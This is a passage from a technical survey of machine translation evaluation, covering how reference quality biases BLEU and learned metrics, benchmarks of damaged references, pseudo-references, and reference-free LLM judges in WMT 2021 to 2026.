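In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested whether different references would correct this bias. They took the output of 22 English-to-German systems from WMT 2019 and commissioned a second reference translation from professional linguists. Other linguists then paraphrased both references, changing the wording as much as possible without altering the meaning. One source sentence was the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The original German reference follows the order of the English,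 while a paraphrase says that the problems in Harlem's churches make the bells fall silent.

Freitag and colleagues had people rate the references for adequacy from 0 to 100. They then calculated Kendall's tau between the systems' BLEU scores and human judgments of the systems:

| Reference | Adequacy | BLEU's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
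| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| All four, pooled by BLEU | – | 0.75 |

The paraphrases produced better system rankings even though people rated them slightly less accurate. They also matched the systems' output far less often. The system that people ranked first scored 43.6 BLEU against the original reference and 15.1 against its paraphrase. Many of its matches with standard references were stock phrases, such as the German for "he said", which occur when both texts follow the English sentence structure. The phrases it most often shared with the paraphrases carried content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" or an earthquake's magnitude.

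This also explains why pooling all four references did not help. BLEU counts a match with any of them, so the stock phrases still score, and the paraphrases add few new matches. A single paraphrase raised tau only modestly, from 0.72 to 0.79, which puts about eight more of the 231 system pairs in the right order. But on the WMT 2018 data, the same method raised BLEU's tau from 0.75 to 0.91.

To test the bias directly, Freitag and colleagues ran a second experiment comparing a baseline system with two systems designed to produce more natural German. One had extra training data made by *back-translation*, in which a program translates real German text into English to create new training pairs. The other used a second model to rewrite its output. People rated both above the baseline, at 87.8 and 86.1 against 84.5. BLEU with the original reference put the baseline first, at 39.4 against 37.9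 and 34.6. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as people did, but only 0.4 points separated the three. Freitag and colleagues suggested that researchers may have discarded good methods because they scored poorly against standard references.

Because human paraphrases are expensive, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added up to 20 machine-made paraphrases to each English reference in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*. Five paraphrases raised BLEU's average system-level correlation by only about 0.02, and adding more brought no further improvement. They also tested human paraphrases on 500 sentences. These corrected 8.3% of BLEU's comparisons between single translations but reversed another 6.5% that had been right. Extra references make it easier for both good and bad translations to match.

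By 2023, large language models could produce better paraphrases. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite each reference in ten ways, such as changing the sentence structure, using synonyms or making the language more formal. They scored each candidate against the original and all ten versions and kept the highest score. On WMT 2022 data for three language pairs, this raised the share of system pairs that BLEU ranked correctly from 71.5% to 77.7%. BERTScore rose from 77.4% to 82.1%, but COMET rose only from 82.8% to 83.9%. BLEU with ten extra references still did worse than COMET with only the original. The extra references mostly showed that different wordings can mean the same thing, which COMET had already learned.

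In Chinese-to-English translation, keeping the highest score from several references improved segment-level agreement by an average of 2.9 points across six metrics, while averaging the scores lowered agreement by 1.1 points. A good candidate has to resemble only one acceptable answer, and averaging penalises it for differing from the rest.

Some of the rewriting instructions, such as changing the tense, could alter the meaning. Tang and colleagues had another GPT-3.5 model check the paraphrases, and it accepted 94.6% of them. Removing the rejected ones made almost no difference to agreement with human judgment. They warn that the method may fail in fields such as finance and biomedicine, where replacing a technical term can make a sentence wrong. Paraphrasing also cannot correct a mistake in the original reference, because a faithful paraphrase repeats it.

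### Tasks with few or many acceptable outputs

Overlap is most informative when a task has few acceptable outputs, as with short factual answers, figures and fixed technical terms. In speech recognition, almost the only acceptable output is the words the speaker said. The standard measure is word error rate, the number of word changes needed to turn the transcript into the reference, divided by the reference's length. Papineni and colleagues modelled BLEU on word error rate but adapted it to allow for differences in wording.

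Papineni and colleagues found that human translators rendered names identically only about 80% of the time when translating from Romance languages and about 60% of the time from Arabic and Chinese.

In sentence translation, the source fixes the meaning but leaves the wording open. Overlap with a reference can therefore help rank systems of clearly different quality over a large test set, but it is unreliable for scoring a single sentence. Summaries vary more, because two people may choose different facts as well as different words. In open-ended dialogue and storytelling, two good outputs may have nothing in common. Ryan's documentation for BLEU in *AutoMetrics* (2025) warns against using it for open-ended dialogue.

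Overlap with references can still be a useful measure when a task has many acceptable outputs, if the references are good and numerous enough. *BLEUBERI* (2025) tested BLEU on one such task, answering general instructions, using references written by language models. BLEU agreed with human preferences nearly as well as leading reward models, which are trained to predict those preferences. Its agreement improved with more references, especially those from stronger models.

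An evaluator can measure how much human outputs for a task vary by scoring one person's output against another's. Lin's ROUGE package includes a procedure that treats each human summary in turn as the candidate and the others as references. If good human outputs score no higher against one another than poor machine outputs score against them, overlap with a reference cannot separate good outputs from bad ones on that task.

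## Checking whether the references are good enough

WMT includes the human reference in its expert evaluations, and annotators mark its errors just as they do for machine translations. Kim and colleagues used these MQM annotations to check the quality of the references. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the two English-to-German references came sixth and ninth of 19, the English-to-Spanish reference eighth of 15, and the Japanese-to-Chinese reference second of 15.

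The best system in 2024 led the best reference by only 0.13 to 0.43 MQM points per segment, less than half the penalty for one minor error. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair, but these percentages partly reflect how strict the annotators were. They marked errors in 86% of the segments in the 2022 English-to-Chinese reference, and it still ranked first.

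Other evidence is more favourable to human translators. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) scored accuracy and fluency separately and found that machine translations had overtaken the human reference on accuracy but remained clearly behind on fluency. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) analysed the 2026 WMT ratings, which cover 44 systems in 16 language pairs, and found that translations people had written from scratch had the highest average score. That ranking is only approximate, because raters saw different segments for different systems and human translations were available for only six of the pairs. Still, it rules out a general claim that references are now worse than the best machine translations, so evaluators have to check the particular set they are using.

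### What planted errors do to a score

To find out how metrics react to bad references, Kim and colleagues built REBEAL, a benchmark of deliberately damaged ones. It starts from human-edited translations of 705 English segments into each of German, Chinese and Korean, and applies seven kinds of error:

| Error | What replaces or joins the correct text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor noise | Scrambled or missing letters | "I ahve a book" |
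| Source copy | Untranslated fragments of the source | "He bought ein Auto" |
| Wrong language | A translation into a third language | "Está agotado" for "He is tired" |
| Unaligned sentence | A neighbouring segment | "He couldn't get up" for "He is tired" |
| Content addition | A neighbouring segment after the correct one | "He is tired. He couldn't get up." |
| Polarity flip | An added or removed negation | "did not improve" for "improved" |
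| Entity swap | A different name of the same type | "Pablo Picasso" for "Vicente Siso" |

Native speakers compared samples of the clean and damaged references and preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time, calling the rest ties.

The main statistic is the *violation rate*. The metric scores the same candidate twice, once with each reference, and the violation rate is the share of segments for which

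M(candidate, damaged reference) > M(candidate, clean reference)

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems with clean and damaged references and counted how many of the 36 system pairs changed order. Two kinds of reference error stood out. The table covers five metrics, including UniTE, a learned metric that can run with or without a reference, and xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET that also marks errors in the translation. The ranges show how results varied across the three language pairs.

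| Metric | Violation rate, entity swap | Pairs reversed, entity swap | Violation rate, wrong language | Pairs reversed, wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.98 | 6–8 | 0.00 | 0–1 |
| BERTScore | 0.95 | 5–7 | 0.00 | 0–1 |
| UniTE | 0.65 | 4–5 | 0.04 | 3–4 |
| xCOMET | 0.27 | 2–3 | 0.12 | 3–4 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.23 | 1–3 | 0.14 | 3–4 |

For the other five kinds of error, no metric's violation rate exceeded 0.07 and at most two system pairs changed order.

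A metric can have a low violation rate and still give the candidate the wrong score. With wrong-language references, chrF has a violation rate of zero because the candidate's score falls by 40 points on average, although the candidate has not changed. The system ranking still holds because all the systems lose about equally. With MetricX-24, the candidate loses only 0.8 points on a 25-point scale, which is closer to what a user would want for an unchanged translation. But when the changes are this small, the score more often rises slightly, and each rise counts as a violation.

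The entity-swap result is harder to interpret. If a candidate correctly names Vicente Siso, changing the name in the reference to Pablo Picasso should lower chrF slightly, because fewer characters match. Instead, chrF rose by 43 points on average, which a change of name alone could hardly cause. One of the benchmark's own examples suggests that the damaged references differ in more than the name. The clean German reference, about a device that runs for four hours on a full charge, is "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden". The damaged version, "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden", inserts a name but also rewords the whole sentence.

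If many damaged references had been reworded in this way, and the new wording was closer to the candidates, chrF would rise despite the wrong name. The results fit this explanation, since chrF rose by 49 points in the segments with the fewest swapped names and by only 33 in those with the most. The violation rates therefore probably reflect both the wrong name and the closer wording, so 0.98 is not a reliable estimate of how often a wrong name alone would cause a violation.

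The risk is still real, because chrF and BERTScore cannot determine which name is correct. Human references occasionally contain wrong names. In the three WMT datasets that record these errors separately, annotators marked a median of 24 named-entity errors per thousand reference segments. Most affected segments had only one, so errors in a real test set are unlikely to reverse the ranking of as many system pairs as REBEAL's damaged references did.

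Kim and colleagues also looked for the effect in naturally occurring errors. WMT 2024 has two human references for English to German, so they treated one as the candidate and scored it against the other. They kept the 288 segments in which the candidate had no marked errors. The reference was free of errors in 73 of these and flawed in 215. The average chrF was 59.9 with clean references and 52.2 with flawed ones, and xCOMET fell from 0.961 to 0.910.

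Bad references may not fully explain that drop, because CometKiwi, a relative of xCOMET that doesn't use references, also fell on the same segments, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments themselves must therefore have differed, perhaps because some were harder to translate. Kim and colleagues also report that chrF's correlation with MQM changed from 0.14 to −0.16 when the reference was flawed, while MetricX-24's barely moved, from 0.26 to 0.24. These correlations are puzzling, because candidates without any marked error should all have the same MQM score. The natural test supports the planted one weakly at best.

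### Whether the source or the reference decides the score

Metrics such as COMET and MetricX use the source as well as the reference, so in principle they could give a bad reference less weight. Gain and colleagues tested how much each input affects the score. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions from ACES, a collection of test cases for translation metrics. They scored each translation once with its own source and reference, once with an unrelated source, and once with an unrelated reference.

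| Metric | Original inputs | Source replaced | Reference replaced | Effect of reference ÷ effect of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 10.4 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

Replacing the source with an unrelated one lowers the COMET score by only 0.04, even though the candidate is no longer a translation of the source COMET is given. Replacing the reference instead lowers the score by 0.44, although the candidate is still a correct translation of its source. The reference mattered more in 99.5% of the examples.

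The newer metrics respond strongly to both the source and the reference. MetricX-24's average combines different results for the two translation directions. Replacing the reference had 1.68 times the effect of replacing the source for translations into English, but 0.99 times for translations out of English. The metric may rely more on whichever text is in English, but Gain and colleagues could not confirm this because every direction they tested had English on one side.

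Gain and colleagues argue that translations should ultimately be judged against the source, because a reference can mistranslate it or settle something it leaves open, such as whether the rejected proposal was Ravi's or Mohan's. This is a convincing account of what a faithful translation is, but it does not follow that a metric will judge better if it relies more on the source. Gain and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues. When GPT-3.5 judged translations with only a reference, it ranked pairs of systems correctly 89.1% of the time. Adding the source lowered this to 87.6%. Gain and colleagues reply that dropping the source for this reason would build the evaluation around a weakness of the judge, which is better at comparing two texts in one language than at comparing across languages. They add that a judge can agree well with people on average and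 still miss omissions, wrong names and other errors that can only be found by checking the source.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but references were still useful in more recent tests. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, Lavie and colleagues found that reference-based baseline metrics outperformed large language models at segment level. That comparison involves different kinds of metric as well as different inputs. Running MetricX-25 with and without references better isolates their effect, and in that test they added at most about one point of segment-level accuracy.

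The replacement test is also harsher than ordinary use, because references in a test set are rarely about something else entirely. In the data used to train metrics, the source and reference nearly always agree, so training provides little information about which to rely on when they conflict. The evidence suggests that a reference is worth keeping as an input but should not outweigh a source that clearly supports the candidate. Gain and colleagues suggest training metrics with some references removed, or having an LLM judge assess the candidate against the source before it receives the reference. They say both ideas still need testing.

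### Post-edited references and pseudo-references

References increasingly begin as machine translations. For its 2026 translation task, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to edit machine output instead of starting from scratch, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. In the test data for that year's metrics, each reference is labeled as a human translation, a *post-edited reference* (a machine translation corrected by people), or a *pseudo-reference* (produced automatically) (WMT, 2026).

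Post-editing saves work, but the result usually keeps some of the machine's wording, so overlap metrics may favour the system that wrote the draft and others like it. The quality of the result also depends heavily on the editor. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with experts in natural language processing (NLP) as editors of specialised texts. The NLP experts changed more and generally produced better results, while the translators made more terminology errors. In the 2026 WMT ratings, post-edited translations came eighth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments, but second when they averaged within each document first. The two averages give the domains very different weights, because a long software document could count as dozens of segments and a spoken one as a single segment.

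Kanojia and colleagues built the pseudo-references for WMT 2026. They needed translations of 3,277 documents across 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference. They generated candidates with seven models, using 26 combinations of model and prompt. Three reference-free metrics (MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET) scored every candidate. A selection program then chose one translation per document, and GPT-5.5 could repair weak choices.

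Their initial selector combined the rankings from MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language identifier flagged 154 of its choices as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were Indonesian texts misclassified as Malay, but the rest were serious errors. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. The metrics had given these fluent texts better scores than correct translations.

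The remedy was to subtract a penalty for the wrong language. The program first standardises each candidate's score, x, using the average μ and standard deviation σ of all usable candidates for the document. If the identifier detects the wrong language with confidence p, the program subtracts 3p:

adjusted score = (x − μ) / σ − 3p

For one film transcript, a Russian candidate had a standardised score of 0.82 and the best Kazakh candidate had 0.71. The identifier classified the Russian candidate with certainty (p = 1), so its adjusted score was 0.82 − 3 = −2.18, and the Kazakh candidate was selected instead. With this penalty, the number of selections the identifier flagged fell from 154 to zero.

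The final selector relied on MetricX-24 and used xCOMET's error marks only to break near-ties. Kanojia and colleagues chose MetricX-24 because it correlated best with human ratings of the strongest translations from WMT 2025 (0.50, against 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi). But across all the 2025 translations, it picked the better of two only 58% of the time.

Human ratings later showed that the selector had chosen poorly on about a third of the rated segments, where it kept a translation from an open-weight model. These pseudo-references scored 14 to 17 points below the six strongest systems in the task on the 100-point ESA scale. On the other two thirds, it kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the pseudo-references scored within about two points of those systems. Differences between the documents don't explain the gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry averaged almost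 the same in both groups. MetricX-24 had on average rated TranslateGemma, an open translation model, above all the others, but human raters gave the pseudo-references from TranslateGemma an average of 54 points, compared with about 80 for those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

Yet the pseudo-references worked about as well as human references for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues scored 30 systems with chrF on segments that had both kinds of reference. The rankings had a Kendall's tau with human judgment of 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human ones, a difference of about two system pairs out of 435. As with the paraphrased references that Freitag and colleagues tested, references that people rate lower can still be good for ranking systems.

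This result comes from one metric, and only from language pairs for which a human reference existed. No one has tested whether pseudo-references work as well for Kazakh or Belarusian, where people would need them most. Pseudo-references can also favour the models that wrote them. GPT-5.5 produced 23% of them and had the highest chrF score against them, but people ranked it eighth.

### An audit of a reference set

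A team can check its own references much as WMT does. It draws a random sample from every domain and mixes the references with outputs from the strongest systems under test. Raters who know both languages then mark errors without knowing which texts are references. They need everything the translator had, including the rest of the document and any video or screenshot. Like WMT's raters in 2026, they can judge three translations of the same source at a time.

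A small sample can reveal a serious problem. If 20 of 200 sampled references contain a major error, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 14%. But even if a sample of 100 references contains no major errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The team should compare the reference with each system on the same segments and average the results both by segment and by document, because that choice moved WMT's post-edited translations six places in the ranking. If the reference is clearly better than every system, closeness to it is reasonable evidence of quality. If the best systems match or beat the reference, a reference-based score may still separate strong systems from weak ones, but it is poor evidence of which of the best systems is better.

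Rating a sample leaves most references unchecked. The team can look for problems in the rest by comparing each reference-based score with one from a closely related metric that ignores the reference. MetricX-24 and UniTE can each run with or without a reference, and CometKiwi can serve as the reference-free counterpart to xCOMET. A bad reference affects only the reference-based score, so an unusually large gap between the two scores is a reason to inspect the segment, although either score could be the wrong one.

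Kim and colleagues measured how well this gap detects damaged references using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged reference produces a larger gap than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was between 0.85 and 0.88 for references that contained untranslated source text or belonged to a neighbouring segment. For references with swapped names, it was 0.52 with xCOMET and its twin, which is close to chance. The gap therefore helps detect references that are obviously out of place, but not fluent ones that name the wrong person.

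Combining the two scores doesn't solve this. Averaging them leaves the violation rate unchanged, because the reference-free score adds the same amount whichever reference the other metric uses. Taking the lower of the two reduced xCOMET's violation rate for the smallest entity swaps from 0.38 to 0.21, but only because the reference-free score was used in 55% to 80% of segments, so most references had no effect on the combined score.

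Some faults are easier to find directly. A language identifier can check every reference in minutes, and it catches wrong-language text that barely affects the scores of learned metrics. A short program can match numbers, dates and web addresses against the source. Names are harder to check because they change spelling or script between languages. Kim and colleagues flagged translation errors in which a capitalised source word was missing from the translation, but only 18% of the flagged cases were real named-entity errors. A bilingual reader has to check the names, starting with the segments where a wrong name would matter most.

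## Scoring translations without a reference

When a set of references fails such an audit, or no references exist, an evaluator has to score each translation against its source. Programs do this in three main ways. Some calculate how probable the translation is under a translation model, some predict the rating a person would give it, and some prompt a large language model to look for errors.

### Translation probability

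Prism-src, which Brian Thompson and Matt Post introduced in 2020, uses a multilingual translation model as the scorer. The model does not write a translation of its own. It takes the candidate one token at a time and calculates how probable each token is, given the source and the tokens before it. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

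Here T is the number of tokens in the candidate. Suppose the source is again "Non parliamo italiano", and the model gives the five tokens of the mistranslation "I don't speak Spanish!" probabilities of 0.05, 0.8, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.05. Their logarithms add up to −10.9 and average −2.2. The eight tokens of the correct "Italian is not a language we know." might get 0.02, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, whose logarithms add up to −13.4 but average −1.7. Averaging puts the correct candidate ahead despite its length. But the score also depends on how predictable the wording is, so "We don't speak Italian." could easily average −0.1, although it is no more accurate.

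The method needs no human ratings, only a translation model, but it favours candidates that resemble what that model would write. A recent example is UvA-MT. Its developers adjusted the language model Gemma 3 so that the probability of a translation would follow its estimated quality, then used the average token probability as the score. They also entered the same model in WMT's translation task, so the metric was scoring its own model's translations. Lavie and colleagues report that in the 2025 test UvA-MT scored 0.466 on SPA, the system-level measure of agreement with people. A metric that found no difference between any two systems, with a p-value of 0.5 for every pair, would score at least 0.5, so UvA-MT must have favoured the worse system fairly often.

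### Predicted ratings

CometKiwi, from 2022, is the reference-free counterpart of COMET-22, trained on the same human ratings. Unlike COMET-22, it processes the source and the candidate together, so its language model can relate "italiano" directly to "Spanish". It learns to predict both a rating for the whole translation and the quality of individual words. Kim, Park and Kim credit this combination with winning WMT's 2022 quality estimation competition (*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, 2026).

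MetricX-25 can score translations with or without a reference. Juraska and colleagues excluded examples with a reference but no source from its second training stage, because MQM scores depend on the source and might mislead a model that cannot use it. They also trained a separate version, MetricX-25-QE, for use without references. On WMT 2024 data, its segment-level accuracy was only 0.1 to 0.6 points higher than MetricX-25's without references. A team that needs both kinds of score therefore loses little accuracy by using only MetricX-25.

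Other machine translations of the same source can partly substitute for a reference. Polycand-2, a relative of COMET, scores a translation using two other systems' translations as additional input. In the 2025 test, it agreed with people somewhat better than CometKiwi did. *PEAR* (2026) describes a metric that takes two candidates together and predicts the difference in their quality. Its scores correlate less with those of other leading metrics than those metrics' scores do with one another. *PEAR* attributes this to a different kind of signal rather than weaker performance. If that is right, the metric would be a useful second opinion.

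### Judges that mark errors

GEMBA, introduced in 2023, prompts a GPT model to score a translation's quality. Its successor, GEMBA-MQM, prompts the model to list errors and their severity without using a reference, then calculates the score from that list. For "I don't speak Spanish!", the model might mark "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor one, which gives −5 − 5 − 1 = −11 with the usual MQM weights. "Italian is not a language we know." should get 0, because unusual wording is not an error.

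A judge can give the same translation different scores on different runs. GEMBA-v2, built on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, therefore scores each segment ten times and combines the results.

FACET, a judge built by the REBEAL researchers, uses three prompts. The first checks accuracy and includes the source. The second checks fluency and leaves the source out, because including it could lead the judge to assess meaning again. The third checks whether names and terms stay consistent across the translated document. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and a segment's score is the negative of the total, so errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 give −6. The consistency check changed 10.1% of segment scores but did not change the overall ranking of systems. Kim and colleagues attribute the small effect to the model's difficulty in tracking names over long documents.

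In FACET's rankings, post-edited human translations came first or second in all six language pairs that had them, while translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. Kim and colleagues, who had no human ratings when they wrote, suggested that the judge might reward polish, or that it might score translations too high when they keep the structure of the source and too low when they are freer. The second explanation fits better with the human ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, which put the translations from scratch roughly first. A judge like this is not reliable for comparing human translators with machines.

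Listing errors also makes a judge slower and more expensive. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried several kinds of prompt and chose one that asks for a score with no list of errors or justification. Their judge uses GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and scores up to 20 segments at once. Scoring the whole WMT 2026 test took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

### WMT from 2021 to 2025

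WMT ran separate competitions for metrics and quality estimation until 2025, although the metrics competition also accepted reference-free entries. At first, the best reference-free metrics were learned ones such as COMET-QE, TransQuest and then CometKiwi. By 2023, GEMBA-MQM could match COMET on English to German. By 2024, the best metrics seemed to work almost as well without references. Juraska and colleagues report that leaving out references lowered the segment-level accuracy of MetricX-24, one of that year's three best metrics, by 0.9 points for Japanese to Chinese and 0.6 for English to German, and made no difference for English to Spanish. At system level, it lost 2.2 points on Japanese to Chinese and 1.0 on English to Spanish, but gained 0.4 on English to German.

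The 2025 test was harder. The organisers chose difficult sources using a program that predicts translation difficulty, and many segments were whole paragraphs. The test covered 16 language pairs, and professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of them. English to Italian had none by design, and the references for English to Maasai were not ready in time. Each pair had about 20 translation systems, and people rated only the half of the sources on which the systems' translations differed most.

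Three pairs of evaluators show what a reference added. The figures, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references, are pairwise accuracy with tie calibration at the segment level and SPA at the system level.

| Evaluator | Segment, with reference | Segment, without | System, with reference | System, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | 0.549 | 0.499 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.539 | 0.524 | 0.727 | 0.681 |
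| COMET-22 and CometKiwi | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.709 | 0.526 |

TASER is a judge built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In every row, the version with a reference did better at both levels, but some gaps measure the effect of the reference better than others. COMET-22 and CometKiwi were trained on the same ratings but use different language models and process their inputs differently, so the gap between them may not be due to the reference alone.

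The TASER versions also seem to differ in more than the reference. Neither version had a reference for Italian and Maasai, yet the one designed to use references still scored higher, with 0.528 against 0.493 at segment level and 0.738 against 0.710 at system level. Chance may have played a part, since these are only two language pairs, but the reference probably accounts for less than the full 0.050 gap in the table. MetricX-25 gives the cleanest comparison, with a segment-level gap of 0.015.

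Its system-level gap has another cause. Some of the translation systems in the test had been tuned to automatic metrics, which can inflate their scores. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, references hardly improved the rankings by two evaluators: MetricX-25 scored 0.749 with references and 0.747 without, and TASER scored 0.840 and 0.836. But CometKiwi still scored far below COMET-22, at 0.551 against 0.770.

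### Why simple metrics led at segment level

The organisers were surprised that the three leading metrics overall at segment level were all older ones that compare the candidate with a reference and do not use the source. YiSi-1, the first of them, compares word meanings through embeddings, much like BERTScore, but gives rare words more weight.

| Evaluator | What it receives | Segment level | System level |
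|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Candidate, reference | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | Candidate, reference | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | Candidate, reference | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Source, candidate | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | Candidate | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | Source, candidate | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| CometKiwi | Source, candidate | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| Claude 4 | Source, candidate | 0.352 | 0.833 |
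| Source-only sentinel | Source | 0.193 | 0.509 |

GPT-4.1 led at system level without a reference, yet at segment level it scored below a sentinel that had no access to the source.

Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible causes: difficult sources, longer segments, fewer segments per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality. Even without the tuned systems, COMET-22 scored below chrF at system level (0.770 against 0.786), so those systems do not fully explain the results. The organisers say the segment-level results need more analysis.

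The way the segment-level statistic treats ties may partly explain this. The source-only sentinel scores every pair as a tie, so it is right only when people also tied the pair. Its score of 0.193 therefore means that people tied about 19% of pairs. Random scores without ties would order half of the remaining 81% correctly, for a score of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored 0.352, worse than random, although it ranked whole systems better than chrF did.

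The judge's low segment-level score is more likely due to ties than to worse-than-random preferences, because it ranked systems so well. It probably gave many pairs of translations the same round number, and each tie counted as an error whenever people preferred one of them. GEMBA-v2's results fit this explanation. It combines ten scores, which produces finer distinctions, and it beat GPT-4.1 at segment level despite using a smaller model from the same family. GPT-4.1 was ahead at system level, where averaging over many segments also produces finer distinctions. The two judges also used different prompts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

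Ties are less likely to explain CometKiwi's result, because learned metrics give scores with many decimal places. CometKiwi may have gained little from the source on such long segments, or the least fluent translations may usually have been the least faithful too, which would let the candidate-only sentinel do well on fluency alone. Either way, a segment-level score just below 0.5 on this test is not evidence that an evaluator compares the translation with its source.

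The quality of the references also mattered. Raters placed the human reference above every system in five language pairs, but ranked it between ninth and thirteenth in English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. Metrics based on overlap or embeddings had system-level scores 0.14 to 0.16 lower in these three pairs than in the other five, while several reference-free judges, mostly small models, scored 0.11 to 0.20 higher.

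The judges never receive the reference, so their improvement must have another cause. Russian, Chinese and German have plenty of training data, so small models probably handle them better than Estonian or Icelandic. Bad references may therefore not explain all of the drop in the overlap metrics. But they are the most likely explanation, because those metrics got worse on languages where the judges got better.

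Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a score difference between two systems has to be to be meaningful. When GPT-4.1 scored one system 1.5 points above another, there was an 80% chance that the difference was statistically significant on GPT-4.1's own scores. The difference had to be 6.1 points for an 80% chance that human ratings also separated the systems. For chrF, the two thresholds were 0.66 and 2.8 points. A statistically significant gain of 2 points from GPT-4.1 may therefore reflect a change that people would not reliably notice. The organisers add that these thresholds do not replace significance tests or human evaluation.

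### The 2026 results

In 2026, reference-free judges led at both the segment and system levels. *Hy-MT3* reproduces part of the official results table, which averages over the eight language pairs that WMT asked entrants to prioritise. The segment-level results use PDP, which gives more weight to large differences in quality, and the system-level results again use SPA.

| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level |
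|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly, on Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best entry not marked as reference-free, an ensemble called bytepop_pro10, scored 0.733 and 0.918, almost the same as the two leading judges. The choice of model mattered much more than access to a reference. An older open model used as a judge did worse than chrF at both levels, and CometKiwi came last.

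The rise from 0.489 to 0.736 between the two tables does not show that judges improved in a year, because the tests differ in almost every respect. For example, translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, while WMT (2026) announced post-edited references and pseudo-references for 2026. The wording of these references can distort chrF scores but cannot affect a judge that does not use them.

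The segment-level statistic also changed. PDP penalizes a judge much less for answering in round numbers than accuracy with ties does. Some evaluators changed rank even though they were the same metrics as before. At segment level, BERTScore was 0.001 behind chrF in 2025 and 0.105 behind in 2026.

The human ratings also came from the new contrastive protocol. Its scores go up in steps of 5 and have more detailed definitions than those of ordinary ESA (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). A score of 85 or more means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and 20 or less means it is unusable. The language pairs were different too, and the judges were newer models.

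Comparisons within 2026 are safer because they use the same translations and ratings. The best reference-free judges beat chrF by 0.135 at segment level and 0.034 at system level. This is good evidence for using a current judge over chrF when the available references resemble those of 2026. It does not show how the judges would compare with chrF if the references were carefully written, or whether a good reference would improve the judges further.

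*Hy-MT3* also tests whether having the judge list errors helps. Its evaluation tool, TransRubric, has a model check a translation against a list of criteria, record each problem with its type and severity, and give a score from 0 to 100. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge and no reference, TransRubric's agreement with people was 0.744 at segment level and 0.920 at system level, compared with 0.736 and 0.924 for the official Gemini entry. Listing errors hardly changed the agreement, but it gives readers specific problems to check.

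Model judges can also be more consistent than people. Ten annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and TransRubric was run ten times on the same texts with two other models as judges. The standard deviation of a translation's scores averaged 15.6 points across the annotators and 3.3 across the runs. But consistent scores can still be wrong. TransRubric agreed with expert-revised scores on only 59.9% of pairs, though that was better than seven of the ten annotators.

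### Languages with little training data

Reference-free scoring is riskiest in languages that the scoring model handles poorly. It may give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. For example, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi scored Russian text higher than correct Kazakh.

The 2025 test included similar cases, such as Serbian in the Latin script instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well evaluators found catastrophic translations into Serbian. A second human rater had an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4.1 had 74% and CometKiwi had 55%. GEMBA-v2 and the reference-free version of TASER, which also use OpenAI models, had 29% and 23%.

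For Egyptian Arabic, the best metrics reached 84%, but the source-only sentinel reached 76% because so many of the translations were catastrophic. The reference-free version of MetricX-25 reached only 77% even though its input includes the name of the dialect, so naming the dialect evidently did not help the metric identify it.

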